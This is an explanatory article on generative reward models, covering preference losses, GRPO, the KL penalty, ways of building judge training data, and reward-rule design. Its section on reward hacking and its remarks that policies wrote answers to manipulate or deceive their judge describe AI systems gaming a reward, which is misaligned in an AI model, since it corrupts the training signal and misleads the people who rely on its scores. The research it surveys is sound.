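# Generative reward models: how language models are trained to judge, and how well they work as graders in reinforcement learning

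## What is a generative reward model?

A generative reward model is a language model that reads a prompt and one or more answers, writes an assessment of the answers, and then scores them or chooses one. Developers use these models mainly to train other language models, with the score or choice serving as the reward in reinforcement learning. In this form of training, a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each one, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those with higher rewards. Scalar reward models, which are older, return only a number.

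One example in *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "Name two animal species that live in the ocean." Answer A is "Dolphin and shark." Answer B is "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins." A scalar reward model might return only a score for each answer, such as 1.2 for A and 0.4 for B (invented numbers). The paper's generative reward model wrote a judgment. It first criticized A for lacking depth and detail, then wrote that the user wanted two species and B named three, and chose A.

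Mahan and colleagues also print a judgment by the same kind of language model with no training for judging. The model goes through six headings (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, level of detail), finds B more helpful and more detailed, and picks B. The headings match the factors listed in a standard instruction for judging chat answers, which Mahan and colleagues adapted for their own prompts and which Lambert (2026) reproduces in full in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. So the untrained model roughly followed its instructions, but it missed the word "two".

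### Learning from preferences

Scalar reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique for goals that people find hard to write down as a rule. Lambert divides it into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect human preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them. Third, they run reinforcement learning on the language model, now called the policy. The policy answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an optimizer adjusts the policy's weights. This step can run through thousands or millions of batches of answers, far more than people could read, so the reward model scores them instead.

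A preference label records only that, for a given prompt, someone liked answer A better than answer B. A reward is a number. The usual bridge between the two is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

With the invented scores above, the difference is 0.8 and the formula gives A a 69% chance of winning. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded labels more probable. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded outcome, which here is 0.37 if the person chose A and 1.17 if the person chose B. A label for B therefore changes the two scores much more than a label for A does.

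The formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 fit the label as well as 1.2 and 0.4, so a Bradley–Terry reward of 1.2 means nothing by itself. Mahan and colleagues point out that this can make the later reinforcement learning difficult, and that earlier work addressed the problem by subtracting the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. They then invert the formula. If p is the probability that an answer beats the reference, the difference in reward equals log(p / (1 − p)), so a probability of 69% gives the same difference of 0.8 as the scores above. This probability can come from any model that can estimate how likely one answer is to beat another, which is their theoretical case for using a language model instead of a scalar reward model.

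A scalar reward model is a language model with a small extra layer. The model reads the prompt and the answer, and the layer turns the model's internal state at the last token (a word or a fragment of one) into the score. The part of the network that normally produces text is unused, so the model has to evaluate the answer in a single pass, without writing out any reasoning.

### Scalar, semi-scalar and generative

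*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts reward models by their output. A scalar model outputs a number. A semi-scalar model writes a critique and also outputs a number from a separate layer. A generative model outputs only text, and a program extracts the score or choice from it.

*Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the semi-scalar design. Someone asks how to improve reward models, and an assistant recommends better preference data and better preference models. The reward model writes that these options are correct but that the response fails to mention generating critiques out loud. Its extra layer then takes the prompt, answer and critique as input and returns a score of 0.379. A reader can follow the critique, but the step from critique to score is as opaque as in any scalar model.

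In the fully generative design, the model writes its verdict as part of its prose. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) gives two typical endings, "The score of this response is 3 out of 5", which is a pointwise judgment, and "Response 1 is better than Response 2", which is a pairwise judgment. Developers fix the verdict's format in the instructions so that it is easy to extract. With the template in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), for instance, the model is told to put a brief summary of its reasoning inside one pair of tags and the letter A or B inside another.

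The two judgments of the ocean animals were both generative in this sense, but the judges differed in their training. A prompted judge is an ordinary language model given instructions on how to judge, while a trained judge has had its weights adjusted on judging tasks. Prompted judges need no training on judging and can be good. Mahan and colleagues cite earlier work in which strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as experts agree with each other. But Ankner and colleagues note that prompted judges generally do worse than scalar reward models at picking the preferred answer of a pair, and that gap was the reason for training judges.

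### Supervised fine-tuning, the KL penalty and GRPO

Three pieces of machinery recur in the training of both judges and policies.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example outputs, which for a judge are written judgments. The loss for each token of an example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. SFT is good at teaching the form of a judgment, but it gives the verdict no extra weight, so a wrong letter at the end counts as only one wrong token among perhaps several hundred.

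Reinforcement learning works at the level of the whole output instead. The model writes something itself, the something receives a reward, and the update makes it more or less likely. The danger is that the model wanders off into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore often keep a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, the reference model, and charge the policy for moving away from it. The quantity to maximize becomes the average of

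reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average over the policy's own answers of log(probability under the policy / probability under the reference), and β sets the price. Suppose the policy has become 20 times as likely as the reference to write a certain answer. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with β at 0.1 that answer pays a charge of 0.3, and a reward of 1.2 shrinks to 0.9.

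*Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) both omit the penalty when they train models on mathematics, in the latter case to encourage exploration. Both use a fixed check of the final answer as the reward. Letting the policy move far from where it started seems easier to defend with such a check than when the reward comes from a model that makes mistakes.

The training algorithm in both is a form of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. A reward tells the optimizer little until there is something to compare it with: 0.6 is good on a hard prompt and bad on an easy one. The standard algorithm before it, proximal policy optimization (PPO), obtained the comparison from a further network that predicts the expected reward, typically about as large as the policy, which costs a great deal of memory. GRPO drops that network.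 It samples several outputs to the same prompt and compares each with the group:

advantage = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four outputs earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the sample standard deviation is 0.5. The successful output gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 1.5, and each of the others gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.5 = −0.5. (With the population standard deviation, 0.433, the values would be 1.73 and −0.58.) Every token of an output receives that output's advantage. The optimizer raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens with a negative advantage. A clipping rule limits how much changing a token's probability can improve the objective in a single update.

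Two properties of this formula matter when a fallible model supplies the rewards. If all outputs in a group earn the same reward, the numerators are zero and the policy learns nothing from the group, which is why *Reasoning Curriculum* keeps only groups that contain at least one right and one wrong output. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the overall size of the differences, so rewards of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 yield the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0. A judge that scores four answers almost equally can therefore change the policy as much as one that scores them far apart, even if the small difference is noise.

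*DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 outputs, a KL penalty coefficient of 0.04, and rewards from a trained reward model. The language model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 82.9% to 88.2%.

### The papers of 2024

Generative reward models emerged as a trained alternative to scalar ones within a few months of 2024. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) started with mathematics, where the reward model judges whether a solution is correct. In the simplest version, the model reads a problem, a solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and the score is the probability it gives to the token "Yes". This version writes no assessment and is generative only in that its verdict is a word from the model's ordinary vocabulary. The same is true of one of Mahan and colleagues' variants, so the name "generative reward model" covered slightly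 more in 2024 than it usually does now. A fuller version in *Generative Verifiers* writes a step-by-step check before answering "Yes" or "No".

One of their problems shows what the check can add. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and takes Netflix for $10 a month, plus a bundle of Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each, at 20% off. He saves $34, but a candidate solution prices the bundle at $8 and gives his savings as $42. A conventionally trained scalar model gave this solution a score of 0.999. The generative model wrote out the step, calculated the bundle price as $16, and gave the solution a score of 0.0015, averaged over many sampled checks. On a harder problem about the equation of a line, a generative model trained only on grade-school problems identified an arithmetic error but scored the wrong solution at 0.438, only slightly below one half. The scalar model gave it 0.827.

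Zhang and colleagues tested the models with Best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N candidate solutions, the reward model ranks them, and only the top one is scored. With solutions from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, selection raised the share of GSM8K problems solved from 73% to 93.4%.

Ankner and colleagues used the semi-scalar approach in the same month. On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, adding critiques improved accuracy by 4.65 percentage points for a model with 8 billion parameters and by 5.84 points for one with 70 billion. The gains were smaller when the reward models chose among 16 new answers to difficult user requests, with the win rate against a fixed opponent rising by 1.84 and 0.89 points respectively. Even these gains may be slightly overstated, because the same model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, supplied the preference labels,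 wrote the example critiques and judged the final comparisons.

Mahan and colleagues compared kinds of reward model on data unlike their training data. They started every model from LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained one set on UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 comparisons of answers to general requests, and another on UltraInteract, which covers mathematics, code and logic. To train their most successful judge, they had it write judgments of labeled pairs, then optimized it to make judgments with the right verdict more likely relative to those with the wrong one. The table compares its accuracy with that of the prompted judge and a Bradley–Terry model. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

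| | Prompted judge | Bradley–Terry model | Trained generative judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on UltraFeedback, tested on held-out UltraFeedback | 67.75% | about 73–74% | 73.9% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback, tested on RewardBench | 75.2% or 77.8% | below 78.9% | 81.9% |
| Trained on UltraInteract, tested on held-out UltraInteract | 68.8% | about 94% | 90.2% |
| Trained on UltraInteract, tested on RewardBench's reasoning tasks | 76.6% | below 50% | 87.2% |

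(The prompted judge had no training in any row, and the paper gives two values for its RewardBench score.)

On familiar data, writing out the judgment did no better than the Bradley–Terry model, and on UltraInteract it scored about four points lower. Its advantage appears on unfamiliar data and is very large in the last row. A model that chooses between two answers and scores below chance has probably learned a cue that favors the wrong answer on the new examples, a problem the trained judge avoided. But after training on UltraInteract, the judge scored 75.0% on the parts of RewardBench that do not test reasoning, three points lower than the prompted judge.

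According to the paper's abstract, the improvement over prompted judges on familiar data is 9 to 31%. These figures match the table only if they are relative gains, since the rise from 67.75% to 73.9% is six percentage points, or 9% of the starting value. The table is not enough to establish a general ranking, because it covers one small base model and two training sets, and Lambert still writes in a September 2026 edition that generative reward models tend to trail existing reward models on the standard evaluations.

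### Tasks that no program can check

The success of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method that needs no reward model, made generative reward models more than an alternative design. In this method, a program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or runs code against tests, and assigns the reward by a fixed rule. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model presented by the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, showed how much this method could achieve. But the rule needs something to check against. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) notes that such work had mostly stayed with mathematical word problems, code and logic puzzles, where well-structured reference answers exist.

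A program can grade the cable problem by looking for 34. Lambert gives an example with no such answer to look for, in which a user says they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. One reply tells them to practice, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. Another acknowledges the stress and suggests a single run-through and one or two points to get across. Most people would see a difference in quality that a string comparison can't detect. Liu and colleagues say that outside the checkable domains, the criteria are more varied and complex, and there is often no reference answer. They built their judge, DeepSeek-GRM, for these domains. A model that can write down which criteria apply to a particular prompt, and then apply them, looks like a natural substitute for a rule-based check.

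It is a substitute with errors in it, though, and reinforcement learning searches for errors.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a policy's reward rises but the quality the reward is meant to measure does not. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which true quality must fall as the reward rises. People who train models have often seen both, but measuring them requires knowing the true quality of many answers, and human labels are expensive.

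Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, solved this by replacing the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treating its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used those labels to train smaller reward models, the proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against the proxies, by reinforcement learning or by picking the best of n samples, and could check the gold model's score at every stage.

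The gold score went up at first and later came down, while the proxy's own score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one, and the initial policy's gold score set to zero, two simple curves fit the results:

best of n: gold score = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d (α − β log d)

Here α describes how much real improvement the proxy offers at first, and β how quickly its errors reduce that improvement. Under best-of-n selection, the gold score peaks at d = α / 2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Beyond the zero point, the policy is worse than it was before optimization, but the proxy's score does not reflect this. The form of the best-of-n curve was chosen using data up to n = 1,000, and the curve then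 predicted results up to n = 60,000.

Part of the loss would occur with any noisy measure. If a proxy's score is the true score plus independent noise of equal variance, selecting for one more point of proxy score brings on average half a point of true improvement, and the other half is noise. Noise of this kind can slow the improvement but cannot reverse it. Because the gold score did reverse, Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise must have a different distribution or the proxy must fail in some more systematic way.

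Larger proxies and more labels both helped, but proxies trained on fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger policy gained less from optimization but did not over-optimize more. The KL penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping training early would have, and did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from the initial policy. The authors warn that this result could depend heavily on their settings.

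All the proxies in these experiments were scalar reward models. The 2024 papers do not fill this gap, since their evidence comes from fixed sets of answers and Best-of-N selection. Mahan and colleagues listed the reward hacking of generative reward models among the questions for future work. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) is one of the studies that have since examined it. The paper distinguishes a judge's static accuracy, meaning its agreement with labels on a fixed set of answers, from the performance of a policy trained on its verdicts.

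## How are the supervised examples made?

Each example in a judge's supervised fine-tuning contains a prompt, one or more answers, and the assessment and verdict that the judge learns to write.

Liu and colleagues give an example of a judgment of this form from their model, DeepSeek-GRM. A student asks for an expansive review of a behavioral neuroscience course, with analogies or metaphors, and gets two long answers. DeepSeek-GRM first lists four weighted criteria for this request: depth of the analogies (30%), coverage of the core material (30%), clarity and organization (20%) and appeal (20%). It then gives a short analysis, which finds both answers comprehensive and clear but the second more creative in its analogies, and scores them 8 and 9. The label for this pair records only that the second answer is better.

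Labels can come from people who compare the answers, or from a stronger model. UltraFeedback, one of DeepSeek's training sets, consists of AI feedback, and Liu and colleagues relabeled part of it because they doubted its quality. For tasks with known answers, a program can make the labels. DeepSeek's researchers sampled solutions to mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, checked the final answers against the known ones, and paired right solutions with wrong ones.

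Written assessments are much scarcer than recorded preferences, because explaining a preference takes a person far longer than recording one. A model therefore writes nearly all of them. The supervised loss treats every token alike, so the judge learns to copy false observations as closely as true ones, and its quality depends heavily on how developers choose the examples.

### Rejective fine-tuning

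DeepSeek-GRM's supervised stage is called "rejective fine-tuning", after the filter that selects its examples. It starts with prompts and answers that already have labels. For each prompt, the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V2.5 writes three judgments, and a program extracts the scores and compares them with the label. When there are several answers, a judgment is correct only if the answer labeled best gets a higher score than every other. When there is one answer, the score must equal the label, which is 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The researchers discard all incorrect judgments. They also discard every prompt on which all three judgments are correct, since it is too easy to teach much.

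Three judgments of a programming task show how the rule works, though DeepSeek-GRM wrote them after its training, so they are only an illustration. The task is to compute a number sequence, and one of the two programs adds an extra term. The first judgment lists a mistake in both programs and scores each an 8. The other two correctly identify the extra term and score the correct program higher, by 9 to 5 and 10 to 7. These two pass, but the first fails because it is a tie, so the prompt would stay in the data.

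The rule depends only on which answer has the top score, so a judgment that misreads both answers and picks the better one by luck also passes. If the sampling model can only guess on a pair, there is a 75% chance that one or two of its three judgments are right, so the pair will usually stay in the data, along with reasons that had nothing to do with the verdict. The chance is only 14% for a pair that the model gets right 95% of the time. The filter is therefore more likely to keep prompts near the limit of the sampling model's ability. Those prompts are probably the most useful to learn from, but they are also where luck affects the judgments most.

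DeepSeek-V2.5 has 236 billion parameters, and Gemma-2-27B, the main model trained on its judgments, has 27 billion, so rejective fine-tuning also passes a larger model's judgments to a smaller one. After this stage alone, the smaller model averaged 68.8% over four test scores, against 67.1% for DeepSeek-V2.5 as a prompted judge. The smaller model may have scored higher because it was trained only on judgments that matched the labels, but the two figures may also come from different prompts.

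### Hinted sampling

On some prompts, the sampling model almost never reached the right verdict, and these prompts contributed no examples. Liu and colleagues therefore also used what they call hinted sampling, in which the model's instructions included the label identifying the best answer. For prompts from the preference set HelpSteer2, the hint also included the strength of the recorded preference. Each prompt got one hinted judgment, and the filter discarded it only if its scores still contradicted the label.

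When the model was given a hint naming the better answer, its critiques sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. Liu and colleagues observed this but did not test the cause, though the set-up suggests one. Without a hint, the model has to work out which of two solutions to a mathematics problem is right. Checking the steps makes a correct verdict more likely, so careful judgments pass the filter more often than careless ones. With the hint, the verdict is right whether or not the model checks anything, so a few sentences praising the named answer are enough to pass. The finished judge gets no hint, so training on such examples teaches it to choose an answer without checking which one is right.

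Liu and colleagues retrained the judge without some of the data. The table gives the average score across the four tests and the score on one of them, PPE Correctness. Each pair in that test contains answers to a task that a program can check, and guessing would score 50%.

| Supervised training data | Average | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 68.8% | 59.6% |
| No hinted judgments | 68.0% | 58.2% |
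| No unhinted judgments | 67.4% | 58.6% |
| No sampled judgments at all | 66.1% | 57.8% |
| No general instruction data | 63.3% | 51.5% |

Both kinds of judgment help. The unhinted ones seem to matter more, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the shortcuts could be the reason, but the evidence for that is thin. The four separate scores behind the 68.0% in the second row average 67.7%, which would halve the gap. On PPE Correctness, where shortcuts ought to do the most harm, the judge trained on hinted judgments scored slightly higher than the one trained on unhinted judgments.

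Leaving out the general instruction data hurt performance the most. This data consisted of about 1.07 million ordinary examples of following instructions, compared with 186,000 sampled judgments. DeepSeek started from the raw pretrained version of Gemma-2-27B, so the model had to learn to follow instructions from the general data.

### Distilling a teacher's judgments

Unlike rejective fine-tuning, distillation can work without labels, because a stronger model, the teacher, supplies both the reasoning and the verdict, and a smaller model learns to reproduce them. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as the teacher. They chose it partly because they could read its reasoning.

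The researchers took 100,000 data points from the preference data released with the Tulu 3 models. Each contains a prompt and two answers from a varied pool of language models. The teacher assessed each answer on its own, at its highest reasoning-effort setting, and gave it a whole-number score from 0 to 9. Each answer made a separate example, and about 164,000 of the 200,000 possible examples remained after filtering. The teacher's instructions emphasized precise instruction following, helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness. The researchers added a rule against answers written to manipulate the score, because policies had produced such answers in preliminary runs.

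The students were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some learned to output only the teacher's score. Others, with up to 8 billion parameters, learned to write the teacher's reasoning before the score. Long reasoning is harder to copy than a single digit. After supervised fine-tuning, 5–10% of the students' outputs were malformed, for instance because the model repeated itself or never stopped.

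Liu, Yu and colleagues measured success with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic of agreement between raters. On the scale used here, 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 41.7 when it gave scores without reasoning. After learning the teacher's scores, it reached 87.8. So most of the agreement can come from scores alone, at least on answers that resemble the training data.

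However, the teacher's reasoning also has its own effect. The researchers had gpt-oss-120b repeat its annotations with less reasoning effort and kept only the examples on which its decision stayed the same. They then trained judges with 8 billion parameters on the short, medium and long versions. After further reinforcement learning, these judges wrote on average 43, 200 and 982 tokens of reasoning, and their agreement with the teacher was 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3. Different verdicts can't explain these results, because the filter removed them. Part of the gap between the short and long versions could come from the amount of data, since only about 125,000 examples passed the filter at the lowest effort.

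### GRAM-R² and reasons for existing labels

Public data sets contain far more labeled pairs than written assessments. In *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2025) start with HelpSteer3, a set of 40,500 comparisons that, unusually, also includes written feedback from people and an analysis comparing the answers. They use these examples to train a Qwen3-14B model that takes a prompt, two answers and the label, and writes a justification of the label. They then use this "preference-proving model" to add reasons to one million labeled pairs from public collections.

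The preference-proving model writes several justifications for each pair, and a formula ranks them:

score = −log P(justification | prompt, answers, label) / log P(justification)

The score is never above zero, and higher is better. Suppose a justification has a log probability of −100 in its context and −200 on its own (invented numbers). Its score is −0.5. A stock phrase with log probabilities of −60 and −66 scores only −0.91. It is more probable in context than the first justification, but it scores lower because it would suit almost any pair. The formula favors justifications that are specific to the pair and its label. It doesn't measure whether they are true, so a specific but false remark about an answer could score well.

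A second model, GRAM-R² itself, learns from the completed judgments. Wang and colleagues built one version from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a smaller one from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. GRAM-R² then goes through three rounds of self-training, each with 500,000 new unlabeled examples from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. In each round:

1. GRAM-R² judges every pair several times, and the majority verdict becomes the label.
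2. The researchers discard labels to which the model gives a low probability.
3. The preference-proving model writes a justification for each remaining label, and simple rules remove texts that are too long, malformed or lacking a rationale for the label.
4. GRAM-R² trains again on the old and new examples together.

After the last round, it gets a final round of fine-tuning on the human-written assessments in HelpSteer3.

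Wrong labels from one round can become training data for the next, and Wang and colleagues introduced the vote and the probability threshold to limit this. Both work best against random mistakes. If GRAM-R² is right 70% of the time on a pair and its verdicts are independent, a majority of five is right 84% of the time, but if it tends to pick the worse answer and is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right 16% of the time. A consistent bias, say toward longer answers, would therefore pass the vote and probably the threshold too, and the preference-proving model would then write a justification for the biased label.

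The finished 8-billion-parameter version of GRAM-R² scored 85.7% on RM-Bench, a test of subtle differences between answers. An ordinary generative reward model trained on the same labeled pairs scored 79.2%. GRAM-R² also had the added reasons and 1.5 million unlabeled examples, so this comparison can't show how much each contributed. When Wang and colleagues varied the amount of training data up to 2.5 million examples, most of the improvement came with the first 1.5 million.

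### Verified outcomes as a filter

CODA (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) is a computer-use agent, which operates software by looking at screenshots and issuing clicks and keystrokes. Its judge decides from the screenshots, rather than from a written answer, whether the agent completed a task. The judge had to supply the training signal on tasks that a language model had generated for scientific software.

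The researchers collected attempts by several agents at tasks from WebArena and OSWorld, two benchmarks for web and desktop use. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the attempts using detailed captions for every screenshot. The researchers kept only the judgments that agreed with the verified result of the task. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that takes images as well as text, on 4,700 labeled samples and some data on describing what changes between screenshots.

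A verified result is a stronger check than a preference label because it shows whether the task succeeded, which isn't a matter of taste. But the judge also has to identify redundant steps and the first step that went wrong. The result alone doesn't show whether the judge identified these correctly, so a judgment that gets the outcome right but the first error wrong could still enter the training data.

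Sun and colleagues tested the judge on attempts from two other benchmarks. Precision is the share of accepted attempts that succeeded, and recall is the share of successful attempts that the judge accepts.

| | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRewardBench | 64.5% | 73.5% | 83.4% | 79.0% |
| ScienceBoard | 41.5% | 43.7% | 80.1% | 80.1% |

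According to the paper's figures, fine-tuning raised the judge's precision on both benchmarks, while recall fell on one and stayed the same on the other. The main text nevertheless credits fine-tuning mainly with better recall. On ScienceBoard, which covers the scientific software CODA was meant for, more than half of the attempts the fine-tuned judge accepted were still failures. Training on verified examples from web and desktop tasks improved its precision there only slightly, and Sun and colleagues combined the judge with repeated votes and a second model.

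### Which errors each method passes on

These projects used different base models, data and tests, so we can't rank the methods by their scores. But the methods clearly differ in what they require and in the mistakes they let into the training data.

| Method | What it needs | Does the writer know the verdict in advance? | Errors likely to get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejective fine-tuning, no hint | Labels, and a model that is sometimes right | No | Right verdicts with wrong reasons |
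| Hinted sampling | Labels | Yes | Skipped reasoning, defenses of wrong labels |
| Distillation from gpt-oss-120b | A strong teacher with readable reasoning | No, it decides the verdict | The teacher's biases |
| GRAM-R² | Some human-written assessments and many pairs | Yes | Reasons fitted to the label, the judge's own earlier mistakes |
| CODA's judge | Tasks with verified outcomes, and strong teachers | No | Wrong details about individual steps |

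Teacher bias is hardest to notice in distillation, because there is no outside label to check the teacher against. In the Meta and Yale experiments, gpt-oss-120b is both the teacher and the gold judge, so a student that copies one of the teacher's mistakes gets a higher agreement score. In practice, some policies trained against these judges learned to write answers that deceived gpt-oss-120b as well.

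The filters in DeepSeek's and CODA's pipelines limit teacher bias in the verdict, but not in the reasoning behind it. If DeepSeek-V2.5 puts too much weight on detail, its judgments still pass whenever the more detailed answer is also the better one. The student then learns to treat detail as a reason to prefer an answer, and may later apply that reasoning to a pair where the shorter answer is better.

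Wrong labels do more damage when the model that writes the assessment knows the label. Suppose an easy pair has a wrong label, and the sampling model recognizes the better answer nine times out of ten. Without a hint, all three of its judgments contradict the label 73% of the time, and the filter discards the pair. With a hint, the model is likely to defend the worse answer, and the filter accepts the defense. The preference-proving model behind GRAM-R² has the same problem on its million labeled pairs, because its task is to justify the label it receives. Wrong labels do occur. When Liu and colleagues reviewed a sample of DeepSeek-GRM's apparent mistakes on the test sets by hand, the reviewer disagreed with the label in a few cases.

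## How does rule-based reinforcement learning train the judge, and what does it add?

A judge learns mostly from other models' assessments during supervised fine-tuning, then from its own in the next stage. It writes several assessments of the same case, a program extracts the verdict from each, and a fixed rule assigns a reward based on how well that verdict matches a known label. This stage needs labels but no example assessments, so ordinary preference data is enough.

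### One update

Liu and colleagues sample four judgments per case when they train DeepSeek-GRM. Suppose answer A is labeled better than answer B, and the four judgments end in scores of (7, 5), (6, 6), (4, 8) and (5, 6) out of 10, with A's score first.

The rule gives a judgment +1 if the answer labeled best has a higher score than every other answer, and −1 otherwise. So (7, 5) gets +1. The other three get −1, because (6, 6) is a tie and (4, 8) and (5, 6) score B higher. The mean reward is −0.5 and the sample standard deviation is 1, so GRPO gives the judgment that ended in (7, 5) an advantage of 1.5 and each of the others −0.5.

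The reward doesn't depend on the size of the lead, so (10, 1) would earn the same as (7, 5). It doesn't depend on the criteria or the critique either, but the update reinforces them together with the scores. If the successful judgment praised A for an analogy that A doesn't contain, that praise also becomes more probable.

Over many updates, such accidents tend to cancel out. Under this rule, a judge that guesses between two answers and never gives a tie earns 0 on average, while one that checks the answers and is right 80% of the time earns 0.6. Judgments that involve checking should therefore get positive advantages more often, and checking should become more common even though nobody labeled the reasoning. But if preferring the longer answer is also right 80% of the time on the training data, the rule rewards that habit just as much.

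Rejective fine-tuning applies the same test of correctness, but it trains the judge only on judgments that pass. Reinforcement learning also makes judgments that fail less likely, and it takes fresh samples from the judge as the judge changes, which is why researchers call it "online". The judge gets no hint about the label during this stage. Liu and colleagues saw the shortcuts in hinted judgments as one reason to add it.

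A group provides no training signal if its four verdicts are all right or all wrong. If the judge is right 5% of the time on a difficult case, only 19% of its groups contain both outcomes. If it is right 30% of the time, 75% do. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore help reinforcement learning simply by making correct verdicts common enough to reinforce. DeepSeek's researchers also removed easy cases, those on which a smaller model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat, was right three times out of three, leaving 237,000 cases.

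### The reward rules

The other projects differ mainly in their rules and in the labels behind them. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained judges at Meta on 22,000 synthetic pairs of answers. For chat prompts, a model wrote the worse answer by responding to a distorted version of the prompt. For mathematics, the worse answer was a solution with a wrong result. The researchers knew which answer was worse because of how they had made each pair.

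*JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used 100,000 training examples with GPT-4's scores as labels. *RoboJudge* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge to score computer-generated videos of robots or human hands handling objects. The judge scores how physically plausible a video is and how well it follows the instruction, and people checked the scores used as labels. *CompassJudger-2* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) combined public judging data with synthetic data. In the Meta and Yale experiments, the labels were scores from the teacher, gpt-oss-120b.

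| Judge | Label | Reward for the verdict | Reward if the verdict is unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM | The best answer, or right/wrong for a single answer | +1 if the scores agree with the label, otherwise −1 | −1 |
| J1 | The better of two answers | 1 if the choice is correct, otherwise 0; in one version, 1 only if it is correct in both orders | 0 |
| CompassJudger-2 | The correct verdict | 1 if the verdict's token matches, otherwise 0 | 0 |
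| JudgeLRM | Two scores from 1 to 10 | 2 for the right order or −1.5 for a wrong one, plus up to 1 for closeness and 0.2 for a wide enough margin | −1 for severe format errors, against +1 for correct format |
| RoboJudge | One score from 1 to 5 | 1 for an exact match, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Meta and Yale, scoring | One score from 0 to 9 | 1 − (error)² / 81 | −1 |
| Meta and Yale, choosing | The better of two answers | 1 if correct, otherwise 0 | −1 |

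(J1 also has versions that write scores, which earn 1 if the scores rank the pair correctly.)

Under GRPO, DeepSeek's rewards of +1 and −1 give the same advantages as J1's 1 and 0. Any two values would, as long as the correct verdict gets the higher one.

In one J1 experiment, Whitehouse and colleagues added a negative reward for wrong verdicts when training their judge with 8 billion parameters. Its score rose by 2.9 points on JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs, but fell by 2.6 points on RM-Bench and by 6.3 points on FollowBenchEval, which tests whether a judge notices violated instructions. If J1 used the usual normalization, the penalty left the advantages unchanged, and these differences are chance variation between training runs. FollowBenchEval has only 205 pairs, so 6.3 points is 13 pairs. A gain of a point or two on a single test is therefore weak evidence for any reward rule.

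#### Format and the KL penalty

DeepSeek's rule has no separate reward for format. Instead, Liu and colleagues use a larger KL penalty to keep the judge close to the fine-tuned model, which already writes in the right format. They tried coefficients of 0, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.08, and training was most stable at 0.08, twice the value used in *DeepSeekMath*. When the coefficient was too small, the judge tended to collapse on parts of the test sets, such as the chat questions in RewardBench, and became biased toward some other domains.

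In the Meta and Yale experiments, Liu, Yu and colleagues dropped the KL penalty because it did not improve their judges. Their rule already gives unreadable output a reward of −1. They also selected and tested their judges on the same mixture of data they trained on, so a collapse on other kinds of prompts would be harder to notice. J1's researchers tried an explicit format reward and saw no overall improvement.

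#### Being right in both orders

Judges that compare two answers often have position bias, meaning that their verdict changes when the answers swap places. A judge that always chooses the first answer is right in one of the two orders, so its average reward is 0.5 under J1's ordinary rule and 0 under a rule that requires a correct verdict in both orders. To apply the second rule, J1 puts both orders of a pair into the same training batch.

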